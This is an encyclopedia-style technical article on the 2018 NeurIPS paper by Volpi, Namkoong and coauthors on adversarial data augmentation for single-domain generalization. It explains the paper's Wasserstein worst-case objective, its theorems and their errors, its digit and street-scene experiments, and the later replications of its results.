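# Volpi, Namkoong and coauthors (2018) on generalizing to unseen domains via adversarial data augmentation

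## The problem of a single training domain and the worst-case objective

*Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* is a machine-learning paper by Riccardo Volpi, Hongseok Namkoong, Ozan Sener, John Duchi, Vittorio Murino and Silvio Savarese, published at NeurIPS in 2018. It presents a way to train an image model on data from one source so that it works better on sources it has never seen. The method, adversarial data augmentation (ADA), repeatedly alters training images to raise the current model's error on them and adds the altered images to the training set.

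A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as scanned digits or photographed house numbers. Developers usually judge a model on a test set from the same domain as the training data. High accuracy on that test set is evidence that the model can handle new examples from that domain, but only weak evidence that it can handle other domains. A digit classifier whose training images all show white strokes on a black background can rely on that contrast without penalty. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) trained small networks that correctly classified at least 99 per cent of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of scanned handwritten digits. Volpi and colleagues trained another small network in the ordinary way on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed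 house numbers. It classified 28.3 per cent of them correctly, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

Volpi, Namkoong and their coauthors were concerned with applications such as self-driving cars, whose vision modules have to work in weather and cities that their training data did not cover. A robot may also use semantic segmentation, which assigns an object class to every pixel of the camera image. Each new task, robot, environment or camera configuration changes the distribution of images, and engineers do not find out which changes matter until they have deployed the model. In these shifts, called covariate shifts, the images look different but the correct label for what they show stays the same.

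### Four settings and the data each needs

Domain adaptation, the oldest response, fits a model to labelled source data and some target data, usually unlabelled. The surveys *Domain Generalization* (2021) and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) both distinguish adaptation from generalization by this access to target inputs. Adaptation suits a known, fixed target, but not the robot, because nobody can sample its targets in advance.

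In domain generalization, the developer has data from several source domains but none from the target. In the methods that Volpi and colleagues discussed, each training example is also labeled with its domain. Differences between the sources give some indication of what varies across domains and what stays constant.

Domain randomization needs a simulator. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) rendered scenes with random, unrealistic textures, on the theory that with enough variety, the real world would look to the model like another variation. Their detector, trained only on simulated images, located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them in clutter. For photographs or medical scans, there is often no simulator to randomize.

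The remaining setting has only one labelled source. Volpi and colleagues suggested calling it "unsupervised" domain generalization, since it needs no domain labels. It is now called single-domain generalization, a name Qiao, Zhao and Peng had already used in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (2020). The definition has hardly changed since. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) still specifies labelled data from one distribution, an unknown and different target distribution, and no alignment, calibration or adaptation with target data. *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization* (2025) describes the problem as significantly harder than the version with several sources. The difficulty is that one source contains no evidence about which of its regularities will fail in other domains, so any method has to assume something about how those domains differ.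 ADA expresses that assumption as a distance between distributions.

### From average loss to worst-case loss

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Write θ for the model's parameters and ℓ(θ; x, y) for its loss on an image x with label y. In classification the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. ERM picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

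minimize over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

This average does not constrain the loss on images that the source never produces, so a model can have a near-perfect average and still behave arbitrarily on a coloured digit.

Distributionally robust optimization replaces the single training distribution with a set of candidates and minimizes the expected loss under the worst of them. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. More recent work often takes as its set all distributions within some distance of the observed data. Volpi and colleagues started from this version. With P₀ for the source distribution, D for the distance and ρ for the radius, the objective is

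minimize over θ: sup { E_P[ℓ(θ; X, Y)] : D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ }

Here E_P is the average under distribution P, and "sup" (supremum) is the highest value the expression can reach or approach. When ρ is zero, the set normally contains only P₀, so the objective is again the average loss on the source. A larger ρ protects against more distributions but usually makes performance on the source somewhat worse.

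The choice of D determines which distributions are in the set. Earlier work commonly used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same events. But as *3D-Learning* (2026) explains, any distribution within a finite divergence of the training distribution must give probability zero to every event that has probability zero under the training distribution. Distributions in such a set can reweight the kinds of image that the source produces, making thick strokes more common and thin ones rarer, but if the source never produces a coloured digit, no distribution in the set contains one.

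The Wasserstein distance has no such restriction. It treats each distribution as a pile of probability mass, with a set cost for moving one unit of mass from any example to any other. A transport plan specifies how much mass to move between each pair of examples to turn the first pile into the second. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest average cost of any such plan. If a data set consists of two images with half the mass each, and one of them moves to a new image at a cost of 4 per unit, the new distribution is at most 2 away from the original. This holds even if the new image never occurred in the training data. Blanchet and Murthy (2016) chose transport costs for this reason in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, and Volpi and colleagues gave the same reason for using them on images.

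### Measuring distance in features

The worst-case objective depends on the cost assigned to turning one image into another. Sinha and colleagues, two of whom went on to co-write the 2018 paper, used the squared distance between pixel values and made the cost of changing the label infinite. They wanted to defend against adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Pixel distance suits that purpose because an imperceptible change is a small change in pixels. For small perturbations and smooth losses, they also proved that training converges and derived a bound on the worst-case loss. They said that for large perturbations their method becomes a heuristic, like competing methods.

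A change of domain is a large perturbation, and pixel distance is a poor way to compare such changes because it can place a recoloured digit further from the original than a different digit. The 2018 experiments used digit images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels. If values run from 0 to 1, painting 900 black background pixels pure red around a white 8 changes one channel by 1 at each pixel, for a squared distance of 900. Erasing 30 white stroke pixels, roughly enough to turn the 8 into a 3, changes all three channels by 1 at each pixel, for a squared distance of 90. In squared distance, the recoloured 8 is ten times as far from the original as the 3 is.

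Volpi and colleagues therefore moved the measurement inside the network. Let g(x) be the output of the last hidden layer for image x, the list of numbers from which the final layer computes its class scores. They called the space of these outputs the semantic space; "feature space" is the plainer term. Their cost is

c_θ((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ½ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² if y = y′, and ∞ if y ≠ y′

and D_θ, the distance in the objective, is the Wasserstein distance with this cost. The subscript is a reminder that the distance depends on the parameters and changes as training goes on.

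The infinite cost of changing a label means that an altered 8 keeps the label 8, but it does not test whether the altered image still looks like an 8. That depends entirely on the feature term, which is supposed to give changes of meaning a high cost and changes of appearance a low one. In the paper's example, adding colour to a grey digit is a large change in pixels but should be a small one in features.

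Whether that expectation holds depends on what the network has learned. Volpi, Namkoong and coauthors based it, in a footnote, on earlier work suggesting that distances between the learned features of high-capacity models typically match differences in visual meaning. A small network trained on a few thousand grey digits is a less promising case. If each colour channel carries the same grey value, the network cannot learn from the training images how to treat a difference between red and green, so its response to colour comes largely from its random starting weights. A referee in the conference's published reviews (2018) raised a related worry, that the distance may not be very informative early in training, when the features are still poor.

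The colour example has a further difficulty. The final layer takes only the features as input, so the loss depends on the image only through g(x). If colouring a digit left its features unchanged, the model would already classify the coloured digit as it does the grey one, and robust training would not help. If colouring moved the features a long way, the coloured digit would be too far from the original for the objective to cover. The objective can therefore help only when a change of appearance shifts the features modestly and that shift raises the loss.

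### The penalty form and the search for each example

Searching over all distributions within a radius is intractable as it stands. Following Sinha and colleagues, the authors replaced the radius with a price γ for each unit of distance:

minimize over θ: sup over P of { E_P[ℓ(θ; X, Y)] − γ D_θ(P, P₀) }

A large γ penalizes movement heavily, so it corresponds to a small radius. The developer sets γ, and the distance the worst-case distribution moves results from that choice.

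The gain from this change is Lemma 1 of the paper, which the authors describe as a minor adaptation of a theorem by Blanchet and Murthy. Define the robust surrogate loss of a single example (x₀, y₀) as the highest score that any replacement image can reach:

φ_γ(θ; x₀, y₀) = sup over x of { ℓ(θ; x, y₀) − γ c_θ((x, y₀), (x₀, y₀)) }

For a continuous loss and any γ ≥ 0, the lemma states that

sup over P of { E_P[ℓ(θ; X, Y)] − γ D_θ(P, P₀) } = E_P₀[φ_γ(θ; X, Y)]

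The left side is a search over all probability distributions, while the right side is an average, over the source distribution, of a separate search for each example. With a finite training set, the number of these searches is finite.

The penalized worst-case objective can be maximized separately for each training image. D_θ is the minimum transport cost between the training distribution and the new one, so subtracting γD_θ from the expected loss amounts to choosing the new distribution and the transport plan together. A plan assigns destinations to the mass that starts at each training image, and its score is the average, over these images, of the loss at the destination minus γ times the cost of getting there. Any resulting distribution is allowed, so each image's destination can be chosen independently. Sending every image to its own best destination therefore maximizes the total score,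 or comes arbitrarily close if no maximum is attained. With a fixed radius instead of a penalty, the images would share one limit on transport cost, and moving one further would leave less for the rest.

Suppose an image has a loss of 0.1 and has two possible replacements, a nearer one with a loss of 1.1 and a transport cost of 0.5, and a further one with a loss of 2 and a transport cost of 3. Each option's score is its loss minus γ times its transport cost, which is zero for the original image. At γ = 1 the scores are 0.1, 0.6 and −1, so the nearer replacement scores highest. At γ = 3 the original image scores highest, and at γ = 0.1 the further replacement does, with a score of 1.7.

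### What a solution would guarantee

Volpi and colleagues wrote that a solution of the radius problem "guarantees good performance" on distributions at distance ρ from the source. The mathematics supports something slightly weaker. If the lowest achievable worst-case loss is V, a model that attains it has an expected loss of at most V on every distribution within ρ of the source. V may still be high. The penalty form gives a bound of the same kind, for any model and any distribution P:

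E_P[ℓ(θ; X, Y)] ≤ E_P₀[φ_γ(θ; X, Y)] + γ D_θ(P, P₀)

The bound rises by γ for every unit of distance, so it is informative only for domains near the source. It limits the average loss, not the loss on an individual image. It also applies to the true source distribution, but the developer has only a sample from that distribution. Sinha and colleagues added a term for sampling error in their own setting and conceded that it may be too large to be practical where security is critical.

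The worst-case objective measures distance between domains in the model's own feature space, so a given radius ρ has no fixed meaning from one network to another. Doubling every feature and halving the weights of the final layer leaves all predictions unchanged but quadruples every squared distance. The treatment of labels further narrows the set of domains the objective covers. Changing a label has infinite transport cost, so two domains with different class proportions are infinitely far apart. A collection of house numbers with a higher proportion of 1s than the training set therefore lies outside every radius, no matter how familiar its images look.

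The paper does not show that the worst-case set contains any particular real domain. Volpi and colleagues did not measure the distance from MNIST to SVHN or to any other target, and they named the unknown size of the shift as a key practical difficulty. Qiao and colleagues later argued that the feature constraint keeps the generated examples too close to the source to imitate a different domain. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) objects that adversarial relaxations of Wasserstein problems can be overly conservative. Both criticisms can hold, because a ball around the source can contain many distributions that no camera would produce and still exclude the target domain, so experiments are needed to show whether the ball includes useful distributions.

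The guarantee also requires finding the worst replacement for each image. Sinha and colleagues showed that finding worst-case input perturbations is NP-hard in general for networks with ReLUs, a very common type of unit, and ADA only approximates the search with gradient ascent.

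## How the method creates harder examples and trains on them

ADA alternates between training a network and adding images on which that network does badly. Volpi and colleagues start from n labelled images and a network with initial weights, and their Algorithm 1 then runs as follows:

1. Train the network for T_min ordinary gradient steps on the current data set.
2. Copy n images drawn at random from the data set.
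3. Move each copy by T_max steps of gradient ascent on its loss minus γ times its feature distance from where it started.
4. Add the moved copies to the data set with their old labels.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there have been K rounds, then train on the enlarged data set to the end.

The third step changes the pixels while keeping the weights fixed. Backpropagation gives the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel value, and each ascent step adds that derivative, times a step size, to the image. The distance term has no effect on the first ascent step because a squared distance has zero slope at its starting point. From the second ascent step on, it pulls the image back toward that starting point.

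For digits, the authors started with 10,000 images and used 100 training steps (T_min) and 15 ascent steps (T_max) of size 1.0. Three rounds enlarged the data set to 40,000 images, three quarters of them generated. For street scenes, they started with 900 images and used 500 training steps, 50 ascent steps of size 2.0 and a single round.

### Stored examples and early features

The method of Sinha and colleagues, on which ADA is based, searches for a new worst-case image at every training step and does not store it. Their training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM. ADA searches only K times and stores the images it finds. Qiao and colleagues trained their digit models for 10,000 steps on batches of 32 images. With that schedule, a new 15-step search for every image would take 4.8 million gradient computations, compared with 450,000 for three rounds of ADA. However, each stored image was hard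 for the network when ADA created it and may be easy for the network a few thousand steps later.

Volpi and colleagues describe training on the generated images as equivalent to gradient steps on the robust surrogate loss, the highest value of loss minus penalty that one image can reach. They rely on a formula in which the surrogate's gradient with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst-case image. The formula applies to the pixel distance of Sinha and colleagues, which does not depend on the weights. ADA's feature distance does depend on the weights, and the formula omits its derivative. The formula also requires the worst-case image under the current weights, not under those of an earlier round. Volpi and colleagues call the procedure heuristic.

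The digit settings partly support the worry about early feature distances that the referee raised in reviewing the paper by Volpi and colleagues. When ADA first measures distances with the network's features, the network has trained for 100 steps on batches of 32. That is 3,200 image draws, so it has been trained on less than a third of the training set. By the third round the total is 9,600 draws, still less than one full pass over the original images. ADA never discards an example, so the images it made with the least developed features stay in the data set to the end. MNIST is an easy data set, and a few hundred steps may be enough to learn usable features, but the paper includes no measurement of this.

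### How far the examples can travel

Each round measures distance from that round's starting images, not from the originals. An image that moves one unit of feature distance in the same direction in each of three rounds incurs a penalty of ½ per round, or 1.5 in total. Measured from the original, the same three-unit move would incur a penalty of 4.5. Later rounds can therefore produce images that a single round with the same γ would rule out.

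The paper gives two versions of this chain. In its equation for round k, every image continues from its own copy from round k − 1, so after three rounds each has moved three times. Algorithm 1 instead draws the images to move from the whole growing data set, so on average only a sixth of the images added in the third round have moved three times. *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a third version, in which every example in the data set gets a moved copy in every round, so the data set doubles each time and reaches 80,000 digits after three rounds instead of 40,000.

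### A worked example with one feature

Suppose a network has a single feature z and two classes, with final-layer weights of +0.5 and −0.5. The first class is the true one. The loss is then log(1 + e^(−z)), and the boundary between the classes is at z = 0. A training image with z = 1 has a loss of 0.313, and the network gives the true class a probability of 0.73. If the search can reach any value of z, it maximizes

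log(1 + e^(−z)) − (γ/2)(z − 1)²

The table gives the exact solution for three values of γ, together with the approximation from the paper's first theorem.

| γ | Worst-case z | Loss there | z from the Newton formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.973 | 0.321 | 0.973 |
| 1 | 0.659 | 0.417 | 0.665 |
| 0.1 | −9.0 | 9.0 | 3.78 |

With γ at 10 or 1, the new example is somewhat harder but stays on the correct side of the boundary. With γ at 0.1, it lies far on the other class's side, where the network gives the true class a probability of about 0.0001, and ADA would still add it with its original label. The feature distance is meant to preserve the example's meaning, but it fails to do so when the maximization is exact and γ is small.

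Repeated rounds can also move an example across the boundary at a moderate γ. If the network did not change between rounds, three rounds at γ = 1 would take z from 1 to 0.66, then to 0.21, and then across the boundary to −0.38. In ADA, the network trains between rounds on examples that keep their old label, which tends to push the boundary away from them. Qiao and colleagues still warned that distance from the source grows with K, and that a large K may change the examples' meaning.

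Stopping the ascent early may prevent the worst of this, depending on how far the network's features move when ADA's steps change the pixels. If the steps acted directly on z, stopping early would not prevent it, because at γ = 0.1, steps of size 1.0 cross the boundary on the fourth step and reach about −5.7 on the fifteenth. The 2018 digit accuracies changed little between γ = 1 and γ = 0.000001, as one would expect if the number of steps limited the movement more than the penalty did.

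### Theorem 1: the direction of the perturbation

Theorem 1 describes where the features of a perturbed image end up. Let z₀ be the original features, ∇ℓ the slope of the loss with respect to them, H the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature, and I the identity matrix. For large γ, the new features are close to

z₀ + (1/γ)(I − H/γ)⁻¹ ∇ℓ

This is a regularized Newton step. Newton's method approximates a function with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at the current point, then moves to the optimum of that quadratic. The distance penalty is the regularization and keeps the step short. For an exact maximizer, as γ grows, the formula's error shrinks at least as fast as 1/γ², while the movement shrinks as 1/γ, so the error becomes smaller relative to the movement. In the example at γ = 10, the formula and the exact answer differ only in the sixth decimal place.

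For the softmax loss used in classification, the slope has a simple form. Write θ_j for the final-layer weights of class j, p_j for the probability that the network gives to that class, and y for the true class. Then

∇ℓ = Σⱼ p_j θ_j − θ_y

To a first approximation, the features move away from the weights of the true class and towards those of the other classes, in proportion to the probability the network gives each one. If the network gives a 4 a substantial probability of being a 9, the features move mainly towards the weights for 9. ADA's changes therefore depend on the current model, unlike a fixed transformation such as rotation or added noise. But the theorem covers only movement in features. Many different pixel changes can produce the same movement, so the theorem does not show whether the new image resembles a digit from another domain.

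### Theorem 2: the effect on training

Theorem 2 concerns the loss that robust training minimizes. For large γ, the surrogate is roughly the ordinary loss plus a multiple of

‖θ_y − Σⱼ p_j θ_j‖²

The sum is a probability-weighted average of the class weights. Minimizing the penalty pulls this average towards the weights of the true class. Ridge regularization, a standard way to limit overfitting, instead penalizes the squared size of the weights, which pulls them towards zero regardless of the image.

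In the two-class example, the penalty is the squared probability of the wrong class times the squared gap between the two weights. At z = 1 it is 0.072. An image at z = 3, which the network classifies with a probability of 0.95, contributes about a thirtieth as much. The penalty therefore comes mostly from images that the network classifies with little confidence or gets wrong.

The printed theorem has an error in its coefficients. Volpi and colleagues state that the surrogate exceeds the ordinary loss by between 1/(γ + L) and 1/(γ − L) times the squared norm, where L bounds how fast the slope of the loss can change. In the appendix, they derive half of each, 1/(2(γ + L)) and 1/(2(γ − L)), but omit the factor of two when they state the theorem. The proceedings version has the same coefficients as the printed theorem.

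The worked example confirms that the derivation is right and the printed statement is wrong. With L = 1 and γ = 10, the surrogate exceeds the loss by 0.0037. This is below the printed bounds of 0.0066 and 0.0080, but within the halved bounds of 0.0033 and 0.0040. The printed upper bound still holds, though it is twice as large as necessary. The printed lower bound fails whenever γ is more than three times L and the slope is not zero. The factor of two changes the strength of the penalty but not its form, so the interpretation still holds.

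### Large γ in the theorems, small γ in the experiments

Both theorems require γ to exceed a measure of how sharply the loss curves. When it does, the penalty outweighs the curvature, and the search over features has a single peak. In the example the greatest curvature is 0.25, so γ = 0.1 fails this condition. The Newton formula then gives z = 3.78, which lies in the wrong direction and has a lower loss than the original image.

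Theorem 2 uses a cruder bound for L, twice the length of the longest class-weight vector times the sum of all the vectors' lengths. If ten digit classes have weight vectors of equal length r, the bound is 20r². The ensemble in the digit experiments used seven values of γ, from 1 down to 0.000001, each a tenth of the last. The theorem covers γ = 1 only if r is below about 0.22, and γ = 0.000001 only if r is below about 0.0002. The paper motivates repeated rounds as a way to solve the worst-case problem for a small radius at a time, but the lowest value of γ barely penalizes distance.

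The theorems also assume that every point in feature space is the feature vector of some image. Real images have bounded pixel values, so the features of a continuous network are bounded too and cannot fill the space. A last hidden layer of ReLUs would also violate the assumption, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The theorems describe exact or nearly exact maximizers, while ADA takes a fixed number of steps of a fixed size. In the example, steps of size 1.0 taken directly on z at γ = 10 would overshoot the peak by more each time.

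For these reasons, the theorems are best read as describing what one mild round of ADA would do if the search worked perfectly. They give no guarantee for the settings used in the ensemble.

### Choosing γ without target data

Developers normally choose a setting such as γ by training several models and comparing them on held-out data. Here the only held-out data come from the source domain, where robustness to other domains doesn't improve a model's score, so the comparison would tend to favour a large γ or no augmentation at all. Volpi and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can properly cross-validate γ under these conditions.

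To avoid choosing a single value, Volpi and coauthors trained one model for each of the seven values and, for each test image, used the prediction of the most confident model. This rule adapts a finding by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel that softmax probabilities help detect unfamiliar inputs. It assumes that the most confident model is the most likely to be right, which may not hold on a domain that none of the seven was trained on.

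The paper is also inconsistent about what confidence means. The text refers to the largest softmax value, but the equation compares the raw class scores before the softmax. Suppose one model gives two classes scores of 5 and 4, and another gives them 3 and 0. The first model has the higher raw score, so it would be selected under the equation. But its top probability is only 0.73, compared with 0.95 for the second model, which would be selected under the text's description.

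Qiao and colleagues measured the ensemble's average accuracy on four unseen digit domains at 55.8 per cent, compared with 54.6 per cent for a single ADA model. The ensemble used 31.9 million parameters and took 22.1 milliseconds per inference, while Qiao and colleagues' own single model used 4.54 million parameters and took 3.07 milliseconds. Volpi and colleagues did not use the ensemble for street scenes, because choosing the most confident model does not directly apply to a task that labels every pixel.

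Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum later studied validation for single-domain generalization in *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024), and knew of no earlier study of the problem. When they compared published methods, accuracy on held-out source images had a weak negative correlation with accuracy on the target domains. They built a new validation set by applying 76 image transformations, in ten groups, to the held-out source images. Across seven combinations of data set and network, models selected on this set reached on average more than 98 per cent of the accuracy of models selected on the test data.

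A developer could choose γ in the same way, by keeping the ADA model that does best on transformed source digits. But Efthymiadis and colleagues did not include ADA in their comparison, and their approach requires the training and validation transformations to differ. When the two overlapped, the validation set overestimated performance. Their approach also replaces one assumption about unseen domains with another, namely that these domains differ from the source data in ways that resemble the listed transformations.

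Other researchers have continued to tune on the test domains. *PEER pressure* (2025), which proposes a training method based on averaging a model's weights over time, follows earlier work in choosing its settings on the target test set. It also reports that on PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), selecting models on the transformed validation set instead of the plain source set raised test accuracy from 43.5 to 49.0 per cent for ERM, and from 57.5 to 59.3 per cent for its own method.

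Even real data from several source domains may not settle such choices. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a rule for choosing general settings such as learning rate and weight decay. The rule holds out whole source domains in turn and favours settings that do well on all of them. Zaveri fixed it in advance and applied it to 14 new target domains. Compared with ordinary pooled validation, it changed accuracy by +0.097 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.685 to +0.960, and did worse on nine of the 14 domains. Efthymiadis and colleagues likewise found a relative gain of only 1.6 per cent when they used their transformed set to tune the learning rate, but 3.9 per cent when they tuned a loss weight that controls how much the network relies on shape. The case for special validation is therefore somewhat stronger for a setting like γ,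 which directly controls robustness to new domains.

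## What the experiments found and how the results held up

Volpi and colleagues tested ADA on digits and simulated street scenes. It beat ERM in most of their tests, usually by a few percentage points. In later papers, the gains ranged from almost nothing to more than in the original tests, depending on the data and the strength of the ERM baseline.

### Digits

The digit models learned from 10,000 MNIST images and then classified images from four other collections. MNIST-M keeps MNIST's handwriting but changes the background. Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced it in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), blending MNIST digits with patches from colour photographs. The handwritten digits in USPS are white on solid black, like MNIST's, as *Adversarial Feature Augmentation for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) notes, but their shapes differ.

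The other two collections, SVHN and SYN, differ from the training digits in almost every way. SVHN's house numbers come from Google Street View, and *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision* (2019) describes the task as classifying the digit at the centre of each crop. SYN contains 500,000 digits drawn in Windows fonts. The digits vary in position, orientation, background, stroke colour and blur, according to *Enlarging Discriminative Power by Adding an Extra Class in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020).

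The table gives accuracy in per cent. The two middle columns use γ = 1.

| Test set | ERM | ADA, K = 1 | ADA, K = 4 | Best of 44 ADA settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3 | 28.4 | 33.5 | 34.6 |
| MNIST-M | 54.8 | 55.7 | 58.4 | 60.1 |
| SYN | 40.6 | 41.8 | 44.1 | 45.0 |
| USPS | 78.9 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 78.8 |

The last column gives the highest score for each dataset from an appendix table covering 11 values of γ and four values of K. Only someone with labelled target data could pick these settings, and no single setting gives all four scores. The K = 4 column is a fairer estimate. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over ten runs, its gains on SVHN, MNIST-M and SYN are about 3.5 to 4.5 standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Its loss on USPS is about 2.5 standard errors.

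Accuracy rose with the number of rounds. Averaged over all values of γ, accuracy on SVHN was 29.6 per cent after one round, 31.3 after two, 32.0 after three and 33.1 after four. Accuracy on MNIST-M and SYN rose more slowly, by about two percentage points each between the first round and the fourth. With two or more rounds, ADA beat ERM on these three test sets at every value of γ.

The value of γ made little difference, although it ranged over ten orders of magnitude. Averaged over K, accuracy on SVHN was 31.9 per cent at γ = 0.000001 and 31.6 per cent at γ = 10,000, with no steady trend between them. Volpi and colleagues welcomed this insensitivity because γ is hard to choose. It is also puzzling, because at γ = 10,000 an exact search would barely change an image's features, and the new examples would add very little.

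The fixed ascent steps may explain this, since at large γ they can overshoot the nearby peak. If so, the large-γ models did not train on worst-case examples within a small radius, and their gains are not evidence for the robust objective. The paper has no control with random perturbations of similar size, which would have shown how much the adversarial direction mattered.

### Feature distance, other regularizers and adaptation

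Volpi and colleagues compared feature distance with the pixel distance used by Sinha and colleagues, and feature distance did better on the unseen domains. However, they used one round and γ = 10,000 for both. The two distances have different units, so the same γ does not limit changes equally. A fairer test would have tuned γ separately for each distance or matched the size of the resulting changes.

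They also compared ADA with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to limit overfitting. ADA at γ = 1 did significantly better on SVHN, MNIST-M and SYN. When they added a single round of ADA to ridge regularization, the combined benefit was roughly the sum of the two separate benefits. This fits the theory that ADA's penalty differs from ridge's, although many unrelated methods would also combine well with ridge.

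The appendix compares ADA with ADDA, a domain adaptation method that uses unlabelled target images to make their features resemble those of the source images. Volpi and colleagues gave both methods the same 10,000 labelled MNIST digits and gave ADDA varying numbers of target images. ADDA was clearly better than ADA on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M, but worse on SYN, even with many target images. ADA scored 43.1 per cent on SYN, only 2.5 points above ERM, so ADDA gained little from the target data there.

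There is no comparison with ADDA on SVHN because ADDA did not converge there. Adapting from MNIST to SVHN was already known to be difficult. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* reports it as a failure case and mentions no other unsupervised method that could do it. ADA's gain of about five points on SVHN is therefore more notable than its final accuracy, which was still only about one in three.

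### The loss on USPS

All 44 ADA settings scored below ERM on USPS. Volpi and colleagues attributed this to the similarity between USPS and MNIST. They argued that ADA optimizes for the worst case and so does not explore the region where USPS lies. They also suggested a trade-off between performance on distant domains and on nearby ones.

The trade-off is the more plausible of the two explanations. A ball that reaches distant domains also contains the nearby ones, so the objective covers them, but it may give up some accuracy on easy distributions to reduce the loss on hard ones. USPS looks similar to MNIST, but ERM misclassified about a fifth of its digits, so it may not be an easy distribution for these networks. The two datasets differ mostly in the shape of the strokes, and ADA's perturbations may not resemble that kind of change.

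### Street scenes

The second task was semantic segmentation on SYNTHIA, a collection of computer-generated driving scenes. Volpi and colleagues used three locations (Highway, New York-like City and Old European Town), each in five conditions (Dawn, Fog, Night, Spring and Winter). They trained each model on 900 images from one location in one condition and tested it on the other two locations in all five conditions. Ten training sets with ten tests each gave 100 comparisons between ERM and ADA. ADA used γ = 1 throughout.

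The measure was mean intersection over union (mIoU), which averages a score over all classes. The score for each class is the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to it, divided by the number assigned to it by the model, the true labels or both. If 100 pixels show a car and the model labels 100 pixels as car, 60 of them correctly, the score for cars is 60/140, or 43 per cent.

The table shows the average of the ten tests for each training set. The last row uses a clean web copy of the appendix where Volpi and colleagues list all 100 results.

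| Training set | ERM mIoU | ADA mIoU | Tests won by ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, Dawn | 16.3 | 22.4 | 10 |
| Highway, Fog | 15.0 | 19.7 | 10 |
| Highway, Night | 13.1 | 21.8 | 10 |
| Highway, Spring | 16.0 | 23.3 | 10 |
| Highway, Winter | 15.9 | 19.4 | 10 |
| New York-like City, Dawn | 19.3 | 23.1 | 10 |
| New York-like City, Fog | 16.6 | 19.9 | 7 |
| New York-like City, Night | 18.7 | 22.2 | 8 |
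| New York-like City, Spring | 20.2 | 17.9 | 1 |
| New York-like City, Winter | 19.0 | 20.0 | 8 |

ADA won 84 of the 100 tests, including all 50 with Highway training data. Its average gain was 6.0 points after training on Highway but only 1.9 after training on New York-like City. The appendix gives no measure of spread for these scores, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. The appendix generally prints the better score in bold, but it bolds ADA's score in five tests that ADA lost.

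The largest gains came after training on Highway at night. In the test on New York-like City in winter, for instance, ADA raised mIoU from 10.9 to 22.0. Volpi and colleagues explained that ERM models trained at night become strongly biased towards dark scenes, and that ADA overcomes this bias. If that were the main reason, the gains should be largest on daytime images, but they were larger on the night tests. The Highway model gained an average of 10.0 points on the two night tests and 8.3 on the other eight. The New York-like City model trained at night gained 4.3 points on the night tests and 3.3 on the others. Since ADA helped these models even when the lighting did not change, some of the benefit must have another cause.

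Training on New York-like City in spring had the opposite result. ERM scored higher on nine of the ten tests, and ADA lowered the average by 2.3 points. The ERM baseline was also strongest with this training set and weakest with Highway at night. Across all ten training sets, ADA tended to gain more where ERM did worse. Some of that pattern would appear by chance, because an unluckily low ERM score also makes the gain look larger.

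### The referees' objections

One referee leaned towards rejecting the paper, mainly because the experiments were limited. The referee asked how the benefit depended on model size and whether it would persist in a model that was already heavily regularized. The referee also requested an analysis of the generated images and of the test images that only ADA classified correctly. After reading the authors' reply, the referee raised the rating slightly but did not change the recommendation. The ridge experiment addresses part of the question about regularization, but only for one round of ADA on a small network.

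Another referee pointed out that ADA lowered performance on USPS. The paper also reported no results on the source domain, the referee noted, so a reader could not tell whether ADA had made the model worse at ordinary MNIST digits.

Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, later reported that ADA classified 99.2 per cent of the MNIST test images correctly, compared with 99.3 per cent for ERM. They used the full MNIST training set, so the drop in accuracy could be larger with 10,000 training images, but a serious drop is unlikely.

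In the same paper, Volpi and Murino directly tested robustness to changes in appearance by searching for the combination of three image changes, such as shifts in contrast, brightness or colour, that most reduced each model's accuracy. An evolutionary search reduced accuracy to 12.2 per cent for ERM and 17.7 per cent for ADA. On negatives of the digits, ERM scored 43.6 per cent and ADA 44.8 per cent. They concluded that ADA was only slightly more resistant than ERM. This is a significant concession because both had worked on the 2018 paper, which used colour changes as its main example of a shift that ADA should handle.

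### Re-running the digit experiments

Three later papers compared ADA with ERM on the same four test sets of digits. The table shows ADA's gain over ERM in percentage points and ERM's average accuracy.

| Comparison | ERM average | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | 49.3 | +7.7 | +7.7 | +5.7 | +0.3 |
| Volpi and colleagues, γ = 1, K = 4 | 50.7 | +5.2 | +3.6 | +3.5 | −2.1 |
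| Zhao and colleagues | 52.9 | +3.8 | +2.7 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Volpi and Murino | 56.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.7 |

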